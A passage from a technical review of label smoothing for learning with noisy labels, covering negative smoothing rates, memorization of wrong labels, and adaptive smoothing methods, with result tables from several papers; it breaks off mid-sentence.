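In the example with ten classes and ρ = 0.4, the corrected rate of −0.667 lowers the loss by 0.6 times the gap on each image where the network favours the given label. If the network always favours the true class, the 64% of images with correct labels get this reduction, and each of the 36% with wrong labels adds about 1.07 times the gap to the loss. The two effects cancel, since 0.64 × 0.6 and 0.36 × 1.07 are both about 0.38, which leaves the clean hard-label loss. A network that memorizes every label gets the reduction on every image.

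| Logit gap | Average loss if the network favours the true class | Average loss if it favours every given label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| 2 | 0.80 | −0.40 |
| 5 | 0.06 | −2.94 |
| 10 | 0.0004 | −6.00 |

Backward correction therefore gives a flexible network a strong incentive to memorize wrong labels, and nothing stops the logits from growing. *SIGUA* (2018) describes this as negative risk that leads to overfitting. The method starts from a version of the loss that stays above zero and also reverses the gradient wherever the corrected loss has become negative.

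If α is below −ρ/(1 − ρ), the total rate is negative, so even the average loss over noisy labels has no minimum. Wei and colleagues' measurements on Waveform, a small two-class dataset, illustrate this. Each entry is the training loss.

| Smoothing rate | Clean labels | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.4 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| −0.25 | −36.8 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| −0.67 | −333 | −28.4 | 0.22 | 0.51 |
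| −1.5 | −97.4 | −61,893 | −95.0 | 0.19 |

At the matching rates of −0.25, −0.67 and −1.5, the loss was close to the clean value of 0.18. Any rate more negative than the matching one sent the loss far below zero.

The same problem appeared in image networks. On CIFAR-100 with ρ = 0.4, a ResNet-34 reached 48.03% accuracy with hard labels, but only 40.30% when trained from the start at α = −0.4 and 22.63% at α = −0.8. On CIFAR-10, with 20% of the labels moved to the next class, training at α = −0.4 gave 19.71%, about twice the accuracy of guessing. Wei and colleagues attribute these results to networks becoming overconfident early and settling in a poor solution. They suggest that this explains why researchers had overlooked negative rates.

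They remedy this by first training the network on hard labels for 120 epochs, so that it learns the main pattern, and then continuing for 100 epochs with the negative rate. After this warm-up, α = −0.4 gave 56.97% on the CIFAR-100 task and 89.60% on the CIFAR-10 task.

### Where the preferred sign changed

Wei and colleagues also trained small networks on two-class tabular datasets from the UCI repository, at noise rates from 0.2 to 0.8. According to the formula, a negative smoothing rate should work better than a positive one once ρ exceeds the best rate for clean labels.

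| Dataset | Best rate on clean labels | Lowest tested noise rate at which a negative rate won |
|---|---|---|
| Splice | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Heart | 0, 0.2 and 0.6 tied | 0.2 |
| Twonorm | 0 to 0.8 tied | 0.4 |
| Banana | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Image | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Waveform | 0 | 0.8 |

Negative rates performed best on all six datasets at the highest noise level, consistent with the general trend. But the formula poorly predicts the noise level at which negative rates become better. On Splice it should be 0.8 but was at most 0.2, and on Waveform a negative rate should have performed best at any noise level but did not until 0.8. Part of the reason is that accuracy on clean labels hardly depends on α, which makes α* hard to identify. On Splice, every rate from 0 to 0.8 gave an accuracy between 97.6% and 98.0%.

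Some of the differences are also too small to mean much. Accuracies on Heart change in steps of about 1.6 points, which suggests a test set of about 60 patients. Wei and colleagues also report the best result over several learning rates for each α, which gives chance more influence on the comparison.

For the larger CIFAR experiments, the table gives the mean accuracy of a ResNet-34 at the best of the positive rates tested (from 0.4 to 0.8) and the best of the negative rates tested (from −0.4 to −6).

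| Dataset and noise rate ρ | Hard labels | Best positive rate | Best negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0 | 91.44% | 93.05% | 93.55% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.22 | 85.08% | 88.88% | 88.94% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.44 | 80.42% | 82.11% | 84.52% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.67 | 75.34% | 74.21% | 77.42% |
| CIFAR-100, 0.40 | 48.03% | 54.26% | 58.35% |
| CIFAR-100, 0.61 | 38.11% | 41.57% | 46.46% |

Positive and negative smoothing rates did equally well at ρ = 0.22, and negative rates did clearly better from 0.4 upwards. Positive smoothing still beat hard labels in every row but one, which agrees with the results of Lukasik and colleagues. Lukasik and colleagues' table of high noise rates doesn't include negative smoothing rates, so the two papers conflict less than you would expect from their titles.

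Much of the gain from negative rates over hard labels probably comes from the warm-up. For each nonzero rate, Wei and colleagues report the better result from direct training or training after a warm-up, while hard labels appear to have had only direct training. Training after the warm-up uses a learning rate of 0.000001, a thousandth of the warm-up's final rate, so it can change the network only slightly. On CIFAR-100 with ρ = 0.4, a warmed-up network reached 54.36% at α = 0.4 and 56.97% at α = −0.4. Training with hard labels after the same warm-up would test this. It would probably reach an accuracy between these two, near 56%, which is about eight points above the 48.03% in the table for hard labels and would leave a gain of two or three points for the best negative rate.

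Neither positive nor negative smoothing was competitive with the strongest methods designed for noisy labels. On CIFAR-100 at ρ = 0.61, Wei and colleagues report 46.58% accuracy for negative smoothing and 60.49% for early-learning regularization, which keeps a network's predictions close to those it made before it began to memorize wrong labels.

### Why very negative rates can work

The best negative rates on CIFAR were mostly −4 or −6, far beyond the matching rate of −0.8 for CIFAR-10 at ρ = 0.44. On Splice and Heart they went as far as −8. These rates look extreme, but the weight they put on the cross-entropy with the uniform distribution, relative to the hard-label loss, is only α/(1 − α). It is −0.5 at α = −1, −0.8 at −4 and −0.89 at −8, so it never passes −1. In the limit, the two copies of the term ln Σ_j exp(z_j) cancel and the loss becomes

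average logit − labelled logit.

This sums to exactly zero over all K possible labels. Hu and Ma (2026), in *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning*, define a symmetric loss as one whose sum over the labels is constant, and such losses tolerate noise when clean labels dominate. For symmetric noise, this is because a uniformly random label contributes the same constant on average whatever the network predicts, so apart from that constant, noise only multiplies the clean-label loss by 1 − ρ. The best network is therefore the same at every noise rate, and there is no need to estimate ρ.

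Wei and colleagues show that, with two equally common classes, two existing methods reach the same limit of negative smoothing, as α goes to −∞. Learning from complementary labels trains a network on which class an image does not belong to. Peer loss subtracts the loss on an image and a label drawn from two different examples, which penalizes the network for agreeing with labels it could not have inferred from the image.

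This limit would explain why Wei and colleagues found that results after a warm-up hardly depended on the exact negative rate. But the limiting loss is linear in the logits and has no minimum, so the outcome depends on the learning rate and on when training stops. This is consistent with their use of a tiny learning rate, and it makes "the best α is −6" a poor rule for a different training recipe.

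### The opposite answer for a memorizing network

Chen, Ziyin and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of How Label Smoothing Affects Generalization*, also derived a best smoothing rate under noise, and theirs is positive. They assume that the network fits its training targets exactly, including the wrong ones. It then gives every training image a probability q for its given label and divides the rest evenly. If a share a of the labels is right, the loss measured on the true labels is

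−a ln q − (1 − a) ln((1 − q)/(K − 1)),

which is lowest at q = a. With ten classes and ρ = 0.4, the best target for the given label is 0.64, which is ordinary smoothing at α = 0.4. In general the best rate is α = ρ, where backward correction would use −ρ/(1 − ρ).

Whether wrong labels call for a positive or a negative smoothing rate depends on how the network learns from them. If it learns the average label of similar images, the noise makes it underconfident, and a negative rate restores the probabilities it would have learned from clean labels. If it memorizes every label, it is right only 64% of the time, and a positive rate lowers its confidence to match. Real networks usually learn the pattern first and memorize the errors later, so the right rate can change from negative to positive during training.

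Chen and colleagues' result concerns the test loss, though. A memorizing network assigns the given label the highest probability at any q above 1/K, so changing q leaves its accuracy at 64%. Their measurements on MNIST and CIFAR-10 closely matched the shape of the predicted test loss. These measurements support the formula as a guide to calibration, but they don't explain why smoothing also raised accuracy in the experiments of Lukasik and colleagues.

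If the test set has as many wrong labels as the training set, which is common when one team labels both, the best q for ten classes and ρ = 0.4 drops to 0.42, or α = 0.64. The training and test labels are corrupted independently, so the total rate for the two rounds of noise is 1 − (1 − 0.4)² = 0.64. A developer who tunes α by the loss on noisy validation data would therefore choose too much smoothing for clean data.

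### Errors that people make

Human errors are rarely symmetric. Suppose people label 30% of dogs as cats but only 10% of cats as dogs. The inverse of this noise matrix gives a "dog" label the targets 1.5 for "dog" and −0.5 for "cat", and a "cat" label the targets 1.17 for "cat" and −0.17 for "dog". One smoothing rate cannot produce both pairs of targets. At α = −0.25, which is right for cats, the average target for the true class is 1 for cats but 0.75 for dogs. An image that is equally likely to show either animal then has an average target of 0.625 for "cat", so the boundary shifts in favour of cats. Wei and colleagues prove that a bias like this remains whenever the two error rates differ, and suggest estimating it on examples that look clean and subtracting it.

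In an asymmetric test on CIFAR-10, each wrong label was the next class in the list. With 20% of labels wrong, the best positive smoothing rate gave 90.49% accuracy and the best negative rate gave 89.70%. With 30% wrong, negative rates were slightly ahead, at 88.33% against 87.90%.

The experiments also included datasets with real labeling errors. CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N contain the original CIFAR images with labels from paid annotators, and Clothing1M consists of shop photographs with unreliable labels. For CIFAR-10N, the "combined" labels merge several annotators' answers, the "single" labels use one annotator's answer, and the "worst" labels use a wrong answer whenever an annotator gave one.

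| Dataset | Hard labels | Backward correction | Best positive rate | Best negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N, combined | 87.77% | 88.13% | 91.57% | 91.97% |
| CIFAR-10N, single | 85.02% | 87.14% | 89.80% | 90.29% |
| CIFAR-10N, worst | 77.69% | 77.61% | 82.76% | 82.99% |
| CIFAR-100N | 55.50% | 57.14% | 55.84% | 58.59% |
| Clothing1M | 68.94% | 69.13% | 73.44% | 74.24% |

Negative rates did better than positive rates in all five comparisons, by 2.75 points on CIFAR-100N and by less than a point elsewhere. On CIFAR-10N, their lead was smallest with the worst labels, although in theory it should grow with the noise. The figures for hard labels and backward correction come from a public leaderboard, so differences in training may explain much of the gap between them and the smoothing results. The comparison between positive and negative rates is more reliable, and it suggests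 that the sign usually matters little for human errors of this kind.

### When the noise rate is unknown

Researchers know the noise rate ρ only in experiments where they added the errors themselves. Hu and Ma say the main weakness of both smoothing and noise-matrix methods is that they depend on accurate noise estimates. Wei and colleagues suggest assuming α* = 0 and estimating ρ with an existing method.

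The two directions of error are not equally costly. If the true rate is ρ and the estimate is r, then smoothing at −r/(1 − r) leaves a total rate of

1 − (1 − ρ)/(1 − r).

With ρ = 0.4 and an estimate of 0.3, the total is 0.14, which is ordinary mild smoothing. With an estimate of 0.5, the total is −0.2, and the average loss has no minimum. On AGNews, overestimating also hurt accuracy more than underestimating. At ρ = 0.27, the matching smoothing rate of −0.36 gave 87.75% accuracy. A rate of −0.15 lowered accuracy by 0.3 points, while −0.6 lowered it by 3.1 points and −1.14 by 9.5. A low estimate is therefore safer, particularly when training from the start without a warm-up.

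### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has mostly used positive rates. Khallaf and Sharoff (2026), in *How Much Noise Can BERT Handle?*, fine-tuned BERT, a language model often used for classification, to recognize complex sentences. They labelled every sentence from Wikipedia as complex and every sentence from Vikidia, an encyclopedia for children, as simple. Many of these labels are wrong, since Wikipedia also contains simple sentences.

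The experiments tested smoothing rates from 0 to 0.2 in steps of 0.05. A rate of 0.1 worked best, 0 made the model overconfident, and 0.15 or more hurt its predictions. The experiments did not include negative rates, so they show only that the usual default of 0.1 worked better than 0 and other small positive rates.

They also combined smoothing with a confidence threshold, removed the sentences this procedure flagged as noisy, and trained on the rest. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

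| Training language | No filtering | Label smoothing with filtering | Noise matrix | Share of sentences removed by smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.521 | 0.812 | 0.834 | 20% |
| French | 0.920 | 0.940 | 0.769 | 25% |

On the larger French dataset, smoothing with filtering gave the best result of any single method. In English, filters based on clustering the sentences reached 0.92, beating both methods in the table. Because the procedure discards a fifth or more of the data, we cannot credit these gains to the softened targets alone.

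The poor French result for the noise matrix is also weak evidence against loss correction. Forward correction multiplies the predictions by the noise matrix, but Khallaf and Sharoff's formula multiplies them by the inverse of that matrix. A network that fitted the noisy labels perfectly under this formula would predict labels with the noise applied twice.

Khallaf and Sharoff checked by hand 230 English sentences from the dataset that three methods had all flagged. They judged 92 to be fine and found wrong difficulty labels on 46. Most of the rest were fragments, leftover markup and lists, for which no smoothing rate gives a correct target.

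*Variational Learning Induces Adaptive Label Smoothing* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares plain smoothing with a training method that in effect adapts the smoothing to each example. The paper reports accuracy gains of up to 9% when label errors swap particular pairs of classes.

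## How label smoothing affects the memorization of wrong labels

Most networks trained on noisy labels learn the general pattern first and memorize the wrong labels later, so label smoothing can help by slowing, weakening or preventing that memorization.

### The pattern first, the errors later

In *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process*, Han, Huang and colleagues (2025) proved that training goes through these two stages in a simple setting. There are two classes, and each input has two parts, a signal that depends only on the true class and random detail unrelated to the class, like the background of a photograph. They flip some labels once, before training, and train a two-layer convolutional network on the resulting hard labels.

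Write s for how strongly the shared signal favours an example's true class, and m for how strongly the network's memory of that example's random detail favours its given label. The margin, by which the given label beats the other one, is then roughly

s + m if the label is right, and m − s if it is wrong.

Early in training, every example affects the weight updates about equally. Most labels are correct and all examples share the signal, so s grows larger than any m. At the end of this stage, the network predicts the true class of every example, including the mislabelled ones.

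In the second stage, the correctly labelled examples have a low loss and contribute only small gradients, while the mislabelled ones still contribute large gradients. Only their random details distinguish the mislabelled examples from the rest, so m grows on them until it exceeds s for a constant fraction of them.

If training stops after the first stage, the test error is close to zero when the inputs have enough dimensions. If training continues until the training loss converges, the error is at least half the smaller of the two classes' flip rates. This lower bound assumes that test inputs contain random details from the training set, with some fresh noise added. The harm could be smaller on inputs whose details are entirely new.

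Han and colleagues saw the same sequence in a VGG network, an older image classifier, trained on airplanes and automobiles from CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels flipped. The share of mislabelled images for which the network predicted the flipped label first fell, then rose to 100%. Maps of the pixels that influenced its predictions showed wings and car outlines at first, and scattered bits of background later.

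### The push from one mislabelled photograph

Suppose a ten-class dataset contains a photograph of a cat labelled "dog". With a hard label, the force that raises the "dog" logit relative to the "cat" logit is

1 + p_cat − p_dog.

Smoothing weakens this force by exactly α at every point in training, as it does for correctly labelled images.

| Point in training | Probability of "cat" | Probability of "dog" | Force, hard label | Force, α = 0.1 |
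|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Pattern learned, ρ = 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 1.60 | 1.50 |
| Halfway to memorization | 0.48 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Label memorized | 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Label memorized with more confidence | 0.001 | 0.99 | 0.01 | −0.09 |

The pattern stops improving at the second row. At ρ = 0.4, there are 16 cat photographs labelled "cat" for each one labelled "dog". The forces on the features that cats share cancel once the predictions match the average labels, and the network can then lower its loss only by picking out individual photographs. A smoothed network reaches this point at slightly softer predictions, 0.586 for "cat" and 0.046 for "dog". When memorization starts, the force towards "dog" on a cat photograph labelled "dog" is 1.44, only 10% weaker than under hard labels.

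Smoothing makes a bigger difference late in training, when it stops the "dog" logit from rising more than about 4.5 above the others. With hard labels, the gap would keep growing. But by then the network already classifies the cat as a dog, so smoothing limits its confidence in the wrong label without correcting the mistake.

Suppose we train a linear classifier to completion on the two-part inputs, and the random details of different examples are orthogonal, as they nearly are in high dimensions. With α = 0.1, training brings every margin to 2.94, so the memorized part m must be 2.94 − s for a right label and 2.94 + s for a wrong one. Hard labels lead to the same boundary, as in the very high-dimensional problems described earlier, so both losses end with every wrong label memorized. In this model, smoothing can reduce memorization only if training stops early or if something else, such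 as weight decay, penalizes memorization.

### Inside a network trained on wrong labels

Lukasik and colleagues measured how much a ResNet-32 had memorized after training on CIFAR-100 with 20% of the labels wrong. They compared its predictions on the training images with both the true and the given labels.

| α | Correctly labelled images: predicts the true class | Mislabelled images: predicts the true class | Mislabelled images: predicts the given label | Mislabelled images: predicts neither |
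|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.75% | 39.92% | 17.88% | 42.20% |
| 0.1 | 87.99% | 48.58% | 12.27% | 39.15% |
| 0.2 | 88.27% | 53.01% | 8.32% | 38.67% |

Smoothing at α = 0.2 cut the share of memorized wrong labels by more than half. That is much more than a 20% weaker push toward those labels would suggest, although a small change in the push can decide the outcome for an image the network is close to memorizing. The share of mislabeled images assigned to their true class rose by 13 points, while the share assigned to their wrong label fell by less than 10, so some of the improvement came from images that the hard-label network had assigned to a third class.

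Even the hard-label network memorized fewer than a fifth of the wrong labels, probably because a ResNet-32 is small for this dataset. These results therefore come from a network that never finished the second stage.

Lukasik and colleagues also plotted the network's confidence in each label on the mislabelled images, relative to the average over all classes. They call these values logits, but the values range from 0 to 1, like probabilities. At α = 0.2, smoothing mainly lowered confidence in the wrong label and also lowered it in the true one. Forward and backward correction instead mainly raised confidence in the true label.

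They projected the penultimate-layer features of three classes onto the plane through the classes' templates, as Müller and colleagues had done, and marked the mislabelled examples in black. As α rose from 0 to 0.2 and 0.7, the features of these examples became more uniform and the network became less confident in their wrong labels. These plots are weaker evidence than the accuracies, because smoothing shrinks all the features, so a smaller projection doesn't necessarily mean less memorization.

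They argue that smoothing works by shrinking the weights, and prove that, for a linear classifier, the term smoothing adds to the loss is lowest when every weight is zero. They illustrate the effect with two clusters of points centred at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), with 5% of the labels in the second cluster flipped. Training with hard labels moved the boundary towards the second cluster. Smoothing moved it back towards the middle, as did a penalty on squared weights.

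Treating each cluster as a single point explains why. At α = 0.1, the average targets correspond to a logit of 2.94 at the clean cluster and −2.25 at the noisy one, which puts the boundary 43% of the way from the noisy cluster to the clean one. The boundary is 35% of the way at α = 0.01 and 47% at α = 0.5, and the ideal is 50%. A linear classifier in two dimensions cannot memorize single points in the middle of a cluster, so this benefit is unrelated to memorization.

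A student network can also learn its teacher's errors. Lukasik and colleagues trained teachers on the noisy labels and distilled each into a student of the same size at a temperature of 2. On CIFAR-100, smoothing the teacher at α = 0.1 raised the student's accuracy from 63.98% to 64.48% for ResNet-32 and from 64.31% to 65.63% for ResNet-56. The reported gains on CIFAR-10 were far larger, from 80.44% to 86.95% for ResNet-32 and from 77.98% to 87.10% for ResNet-56. But the two CIFAR-10 baselines are identical to the figures reported for networks trained on hard labels without distillation, so the comparison may not isolate the effect of smoothing the teacher.

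### Later measurements of memorization

*Memorization-Dilation* provides the clearest later check by measuring memorization in the penultimate-layer features. It sums, over all training images with corrupted labels, the distance between each image's features and the average features of test images from its true class. Memorizing a wrong label increases this distance because it moves the image's features away from those of its true class.

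The networks had nine hidden layers of 2,048 units, far more than the task needed, and trained for 200 epochs with a small weight decay. Each learned to separate two classes from MNIST, FashionMNIST, CIFAR-10 or SVHN (a set of house-number photographs), with noise rates from 0.025 to 0.4. At the same noise rate, networks trained on smoothed labels (α = 0.1) memorized less than those trained on hard labels. They were also more accurate on test images, except at very low noise on CIFAR-10.

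The experiments also measured dilation, the spread of test images within each class relative to the distance between classes. Dilation rose with memorization along the same curve for both losses. Smoothing therefore changed how much the network memorized, but not how much dilation accompanied a given amount of memorization. With squared error, dilation followed a different curve.

The distance measure of memorization depends on the size of the features, so smoothing could lower it just by shrinking them. The shared curve also answers this objection. Dilation is a ratio, so if smoothing had only shrunk the features, measured memorization would have fallen while dilation stayed the same, and the two curves would have separated.

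These results, from much larger networks, support the finding of Lukasik and colleagues, though the main experiments used only two classes. But lower confidence is not always an advantage. Wei and colleagues found that, on CIFAR-10 test images, negative smoothing rates made the network more confident in its correct predictions and less confident in its wrong ones than positive rates did. This is consistent with smoothing lowering confidence in the true label as well as the wrong one.

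### Inputs the network rarely sees

A network can learn the average label of similar images only if there are enough of them. Liu (2021), in *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise*, analysed inputs that appear l times in the training set, each time with an independently drawn label. The copies need not be identical. Liu's example is a group of similar cat photographs labelled by different paid annotators.

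The analysis assumes that the network memorizes the labels of such a group, so that its predicted probabilities equal the shares of the labels. Let a be the share of correct labels in a group. With two classes and symmetric noise, the probability that the network gives the true class becomes

label smoothing: ½ + (1 − α)(a − ½)

loss correction: ½ + (a − ½)/(1 − ρ), cut off at 0 and 1.

Smoothing moves the prediction towards one half, while loss correction moves it away. If a photograph appears once, with a wrong label, then a = 0, and smoothing at α = 0.1 leaves a probability of 0.05 on the true class. Loss correction at ρ = 0.4 gives −0.33, which is cut off at 0, so the network assigns the wrong label a probability of 1.

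Liu's theorem for two classes follows the same logic. Loss correction has a lower error than label smoothing when most of an input's noisy labels are correct, and a higher error when most are wrong. The table gives the probability that most are wrong.

| Copies of the input | ρ = 0.4 (20% of labels wrong) | ρ = 0.8 (40% of labels wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 40% |
| 3 | 10% | 35% |
| 5 | 6% | 32% |
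| 11 | 1% | 25% |

Loss correction is therefore a good choice for common inputs at moderate noise. According to Liu's bounds, memorized errors on common inputs also reduce overall accuracy the most, so correcting them is most useful. Liu recommends smoothing as the safer method for rare inputs and very high noise.

This argument is weaker than it appears, because Liu counts errors as if the network drew its answer at random from its predicted probabilities, whereas most classifiers choose the most probable class. Neither formula moves a predicted probability across one half, so these classifiers give the same answer with smoothing, loss correction or hard labels.

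Smoothing does not have a lower average error than loss correction under Liu's measure either. For an input seen once at ρ = 0.4, the expected error is 20% with loss correction. With smoothing at α = 0.1, it is 5% when the label is right and 95% when it is wrong, or 23% overall. Smoothing reduces the error on inputs with wrong labels but raises it on those with right labels.

Smoothing does lower the cross-entropy loss. On the same input, the expected loss against the true label is 0.64 at α = 0.1 and 0.50 at α = 0.4, while a network that puts full confidence in a wrong label has an infinite loss. Liu's argument therefore supports smoothing as a way to get sensible probabilities on rare inputs, but it doesn't explain the accuracy gains in the experiments above.

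Liu also points out that the usual argument for loss correction does not apply to a network that has memorized the given labels. The proof that the corrected loss is unbiased assumes that the network's prediction does not depend on the given label once the true class is known, and memorization violates this assumption.

### Fresh flips and sparse features

If, at every training step, we replace each label with probability α by a class drawn uniformly at random, the average loss is the same as with smoothing but the gradients are noisier. Suppose there are ten classes, α = 0.1, and the model assigns probability 0.91 to "dog" for a correctly labelled dog photograph. With smoothing, the gradient on the "dog" logit is zero. With random replacement, the gradient has size 0.09 and pushes the logit up in 91% of the steps, and has size 0.91 and pushes it down in the other 9%. These gradients average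 to zero, but they keep the weights moving.

Cornacchia and colleagues studied how such flips affect networks of ReLU units, which output zero whenever their input is negative. They prove that a small gradient step on a misclassified example reduces the size of the weights in every layer, for two classes and common losses. The proof is short for a single unit with weights w and the hinge loss, where a step of size η gives

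‖w_new‖² = ‖w‖² + 2η y(w · x) + η²‖x‖².

The middle term is negative because the unit misclassifies x, and it outweighs the last term when η is small. Label flips keep turning correctly classified examples into misclassified ones, so they keep shrinking the weights.

To first order, a step changes the squared size of each layer in proportion to the margin times the force on the margin. With hard labels, this product is negative only when the margin is negative. With smoothing, it is also negative when the margin exceeds the value that minimizes the loss, so examples that the network fits too confidently also shrink the weights.

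When every label is random, the weights of a network without bias terms (constants added to each unit's input) eventually decay to almost zero. If the network has bias terms, its hidden units eventually stop responding to nearly all inputs.

With milder label flipping, the network still works but has fewer active units. On MNIST, with a hidden layer of 600 units, a flip probability of 0.1 reduced the share of units active on a typical image from 25% to 6% and also lowered test error. The units also became more specialized, with most responding mainly to one digit. Cornacchia and colleagues suggest that this explains the tight clusters that Müller and colleagues saw.

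They tested smoothing itself on a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10. The share of active units among the 4,096 in the penultimate layer fell from 46.9% without smoothing to 27.5% at α = 0.1, while accuracy stayed slightly above 92%. Smoothing therefore made features sparser, though less so than flips did, without improving accuracy. Both datasets had their original labels, so these experiments do not show that sparse features prevent a network from memorizing wrong labels already in its training set.

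### Memorized detail that stops growing

Huang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization*, studied fresh flips on the same kind of two-part input, but starting from correct labels and with a signal much weaker than the random detail. They use "noise memorization" to mean the growth of m, the network's memory of the random detail. In this setting, noise memorization helps the network fit correct labels, but it is harmful because it leaves little need to learn the signal.

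Ordinary gradient descent provably drives the training loss to almost zero by memorizing details of the training data, and leaves a test error of at least 24%. When the label flips are redrawn during training, the training loss stays well above zero, but the test error approaches zero if the inputs have enough dimensions.

At first, both the signal and the memorized detail grow in either case. Then the flips limit memorization. Each example's random detail is unique to it, so each flip directly undoes some of what the network has memorized about that example. All the examples contribute to the signal, so the effect of the flips on it averages out, and it keeps growing until it dominates.

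For a flip probability p, the two pushes on an example balance at a margin of ln((1 − p)/p), which is 2.2 at p = 0.1. Smoothing at α = 2p has the same best margin, so it also caps memorization. But with smoothing, the push on every example fades as its margin approaches this value, and so does the push on the signal. When the signal is weak, the memorized details bring the margins to this value before the signal has grown much, so smoothing would probably fail much as hard labels do. Huang and colleagues did not test this, and they caution that the two methods can train differently despite having the same average loss.

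Researchers trained a VGG-16 for 5,000 epochs on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with added high-frequency noise. Flipping 20% of the labels afresh at each step gave higher test accuracy than ordinary gradient descent at every level of image noise, and the advantage grew as the noise increased.

In the two-stage account of Han and colleagues, the flips happen only once and have the opposite effect to fresh flips. A fixed wrong label pushes in the same direction at every step, so the network's memory of that example's details builds up until it outweighs the signal. The two theorems also assume different signal strengths, so they cannot be used to compare fixed and fresh flips directly on the same data.

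The result of Huang and colleagues also does not show that fresh flips would protect a network from wrong labels already in its dataset. If the dataset calls a cat a dog, replacing that label with a random class in 10% of the steps still leaves "dog" as the target in 91% of them. The average target is the same as with smoothing, and it still favours the wrong class.

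## Combining label smoothing with other methods for noisy labels

Plain label smoothing softens every label by the same amount, although most labels in a noisy dataset are right. A smoothing rate high enough to keep a network from memorizing a cat labelled "dog" also weakens the correct labels. The methods below compute a softened target for each class or each example, mostly from the network's own predictions, which are often more accurate than the labels early in training.

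### Average predictions for each class

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Delving Deep into Label Smoothing*, proposed online label smoothing. In each epoch, they average the network's predicted probabilities over the training images that it assigns to their labelled class. This gives one list of probabilities, S_y, for each class y, and the next epoch trains on

a × (hard-label loss) + (1 − a) × (cross-entropy between S_y and the prediction),

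where a is a fixed weight between 0 and 1. S_y starts out uniform, so the first epoch is ordinary smoothing at α = 1 − a. Later, the list for "cat" puts more probability on "dog" than on "truck".

They trained a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100 after changing a share of the labels to a randomly chosen wrong class. The table gives the average accuracy over three runs.

| Wrong labels | Hard labels | Label smoothing | Online label smoothing |
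|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73.19% | 73.63% | 74.76% |
| 20% | 62.25% | 64.52% | 67.33% |
| 40% | 52.93% | 56.01% | 61.14% |
| 60% | 37.94% | 40.49% | 49.96% |
| 80% | 18.44% | 19.64% | 21.78% |

The lead over plain smoothing grows from 1.1 points on clean labels to 9.5 points when 60% of labels are wrong. Tuning the plain smoothing rate to the noise might shrink this lead, since Lukasik and colleagues found that the best rates on noisy CIFAR-100 were far above the usual 0.1.

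Zhang and colleagues attribute the gain to the second term, which pulls each image's prediction towards those of the other images in its class and so makes wrong labels harder to fit. The targets also depend on the network's confidence. If the network matched its targets exactly, its confidence c in the labelled class would become a + (1 − a)c after each epoch and approach 1, the hard label. The targets therefore stay soft only while the network fails to fit its training labels, and wrong labels prolong that phase.

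### More smoothing for suspect examples

Online smoothing still gives a cat labelled "dog" the same target as a real dog. Ko, Yi and Yun (2022), in *A Gift from Label Smoothing*, instead set the smoothing rate of each example to

α_i = 1 − (the probability the network gives to the example's label).

Predictions fluctuate during training, so the method computes this probability from a running average of the logits, with a weight of 0.7 on the old average and 0.3 on the new logits. It then multiplies the average by three to separate likely and unlikely labels more sharply. If a ten-class network gives the true class a probability of 0.64 and each other class 0.04, then without the multiplication a correct label would get a rate of 0.36 and a wrong one 0.96. With it, the rates are 0.002 and 0.9998.

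They apply this smoothing to small auxiliary classifiers attached after each block of layers, and train the main classifier on hard labels. The total loss is the main classifier's loss plus twice the sum of the auxiliary losses. They prove that the smoothing term is lowest when the features feeding a classifier are zero. Under further assumptions, lowering this term also makes the output less sensitive to small changes in the input. The auxiliary classifiers bring this effect to the earlier layers without making the final predictions less confident. The printed formula omits the factor 1/K from the smoothing term, where K is the number of classes. This would make smoothing ten times as strong on CIFAR-10 as in the standard definition.

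Their tests on CIFAR-10 separate the parts of the method. In the last column, the chance of a wrong label depends on the image.

| Smoothing | 20% symmetric | 50% symmetric | 40% asymmetric | 40% image-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same rate for all | 87.3% | 69.5% | 78.7% | 59.2% |
| Same rate, auxiliary classifiers | 91.1% | 84.7% | 87.2% | 77.0% |
| Adaptive rate | 90.0% | 82.0% | 85.1% | 74.8% |
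| Adaptive rate, auxiliary classifiers | 91.8% | 86.6% | 90.0% | 78.8% |
| Full method, with running average | 92.2% | 88.0% | 90.3% | 81.4% |

At 50% noise, the full method is 18.5 points more accurate than plain smoothing, but auxiliary classifiers with one fixed rate account for 15.2 of those points. Adapting the rate adds only 1.9 to that. Plain smoothing also did worse than the 78.2% accuracy that Ko and colleagues list for hard labels at this noise level, a figure they took from another paper.

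### Each example's own past predictions

A more direct approach moves the target towards what the network predicts for that particular image. Lu, Xu and He (2023), in *Rethinking Label Refurbishment*, compare several such rules. In the oldest, called bootstrapping, the target is

(1 − α) × one-hot label + α × current prediction.

Bootstrapping mixes the label with the network's own prediction, which is given weight α. Unlike label smoothing, it can change which class has the highest target. If a cat is labelled "dog" and the network rates it 0.64 "cat" and 0.04 "dog", the target for "cat" is higher than the target for "dog" once α exceeds 0.625. Lu and colleagues found that an α of 0.6 to 0.7 worked best, but the original bootstrapping paper had suggested 0.05, which would leave the target for "dog" at 0.95. Such a small weight may be why bootstrapping had a higher error than hard labels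 in three of the five columns of the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, including the one with clean labels.

For plain smoothing, the best rate under symmetric noise was 0.8 or 0.9. Lu and colleagues observed that such strong smoothing keeps the weights close to their starting values, and analysed this using a theory of very wide networks trained on squared error. But in their solution, smoothing multiplies every class's output by 1 − α and adds the same amount to each, so the network makes the same decisions as with hard labels. The gain in accuracy must come from a factor outside the theory, such as the limited length of training.

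Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, keep the label and add a penalty for abandoning earlier predictions. For each example they store a running average t of the predicted probabilities p and train on
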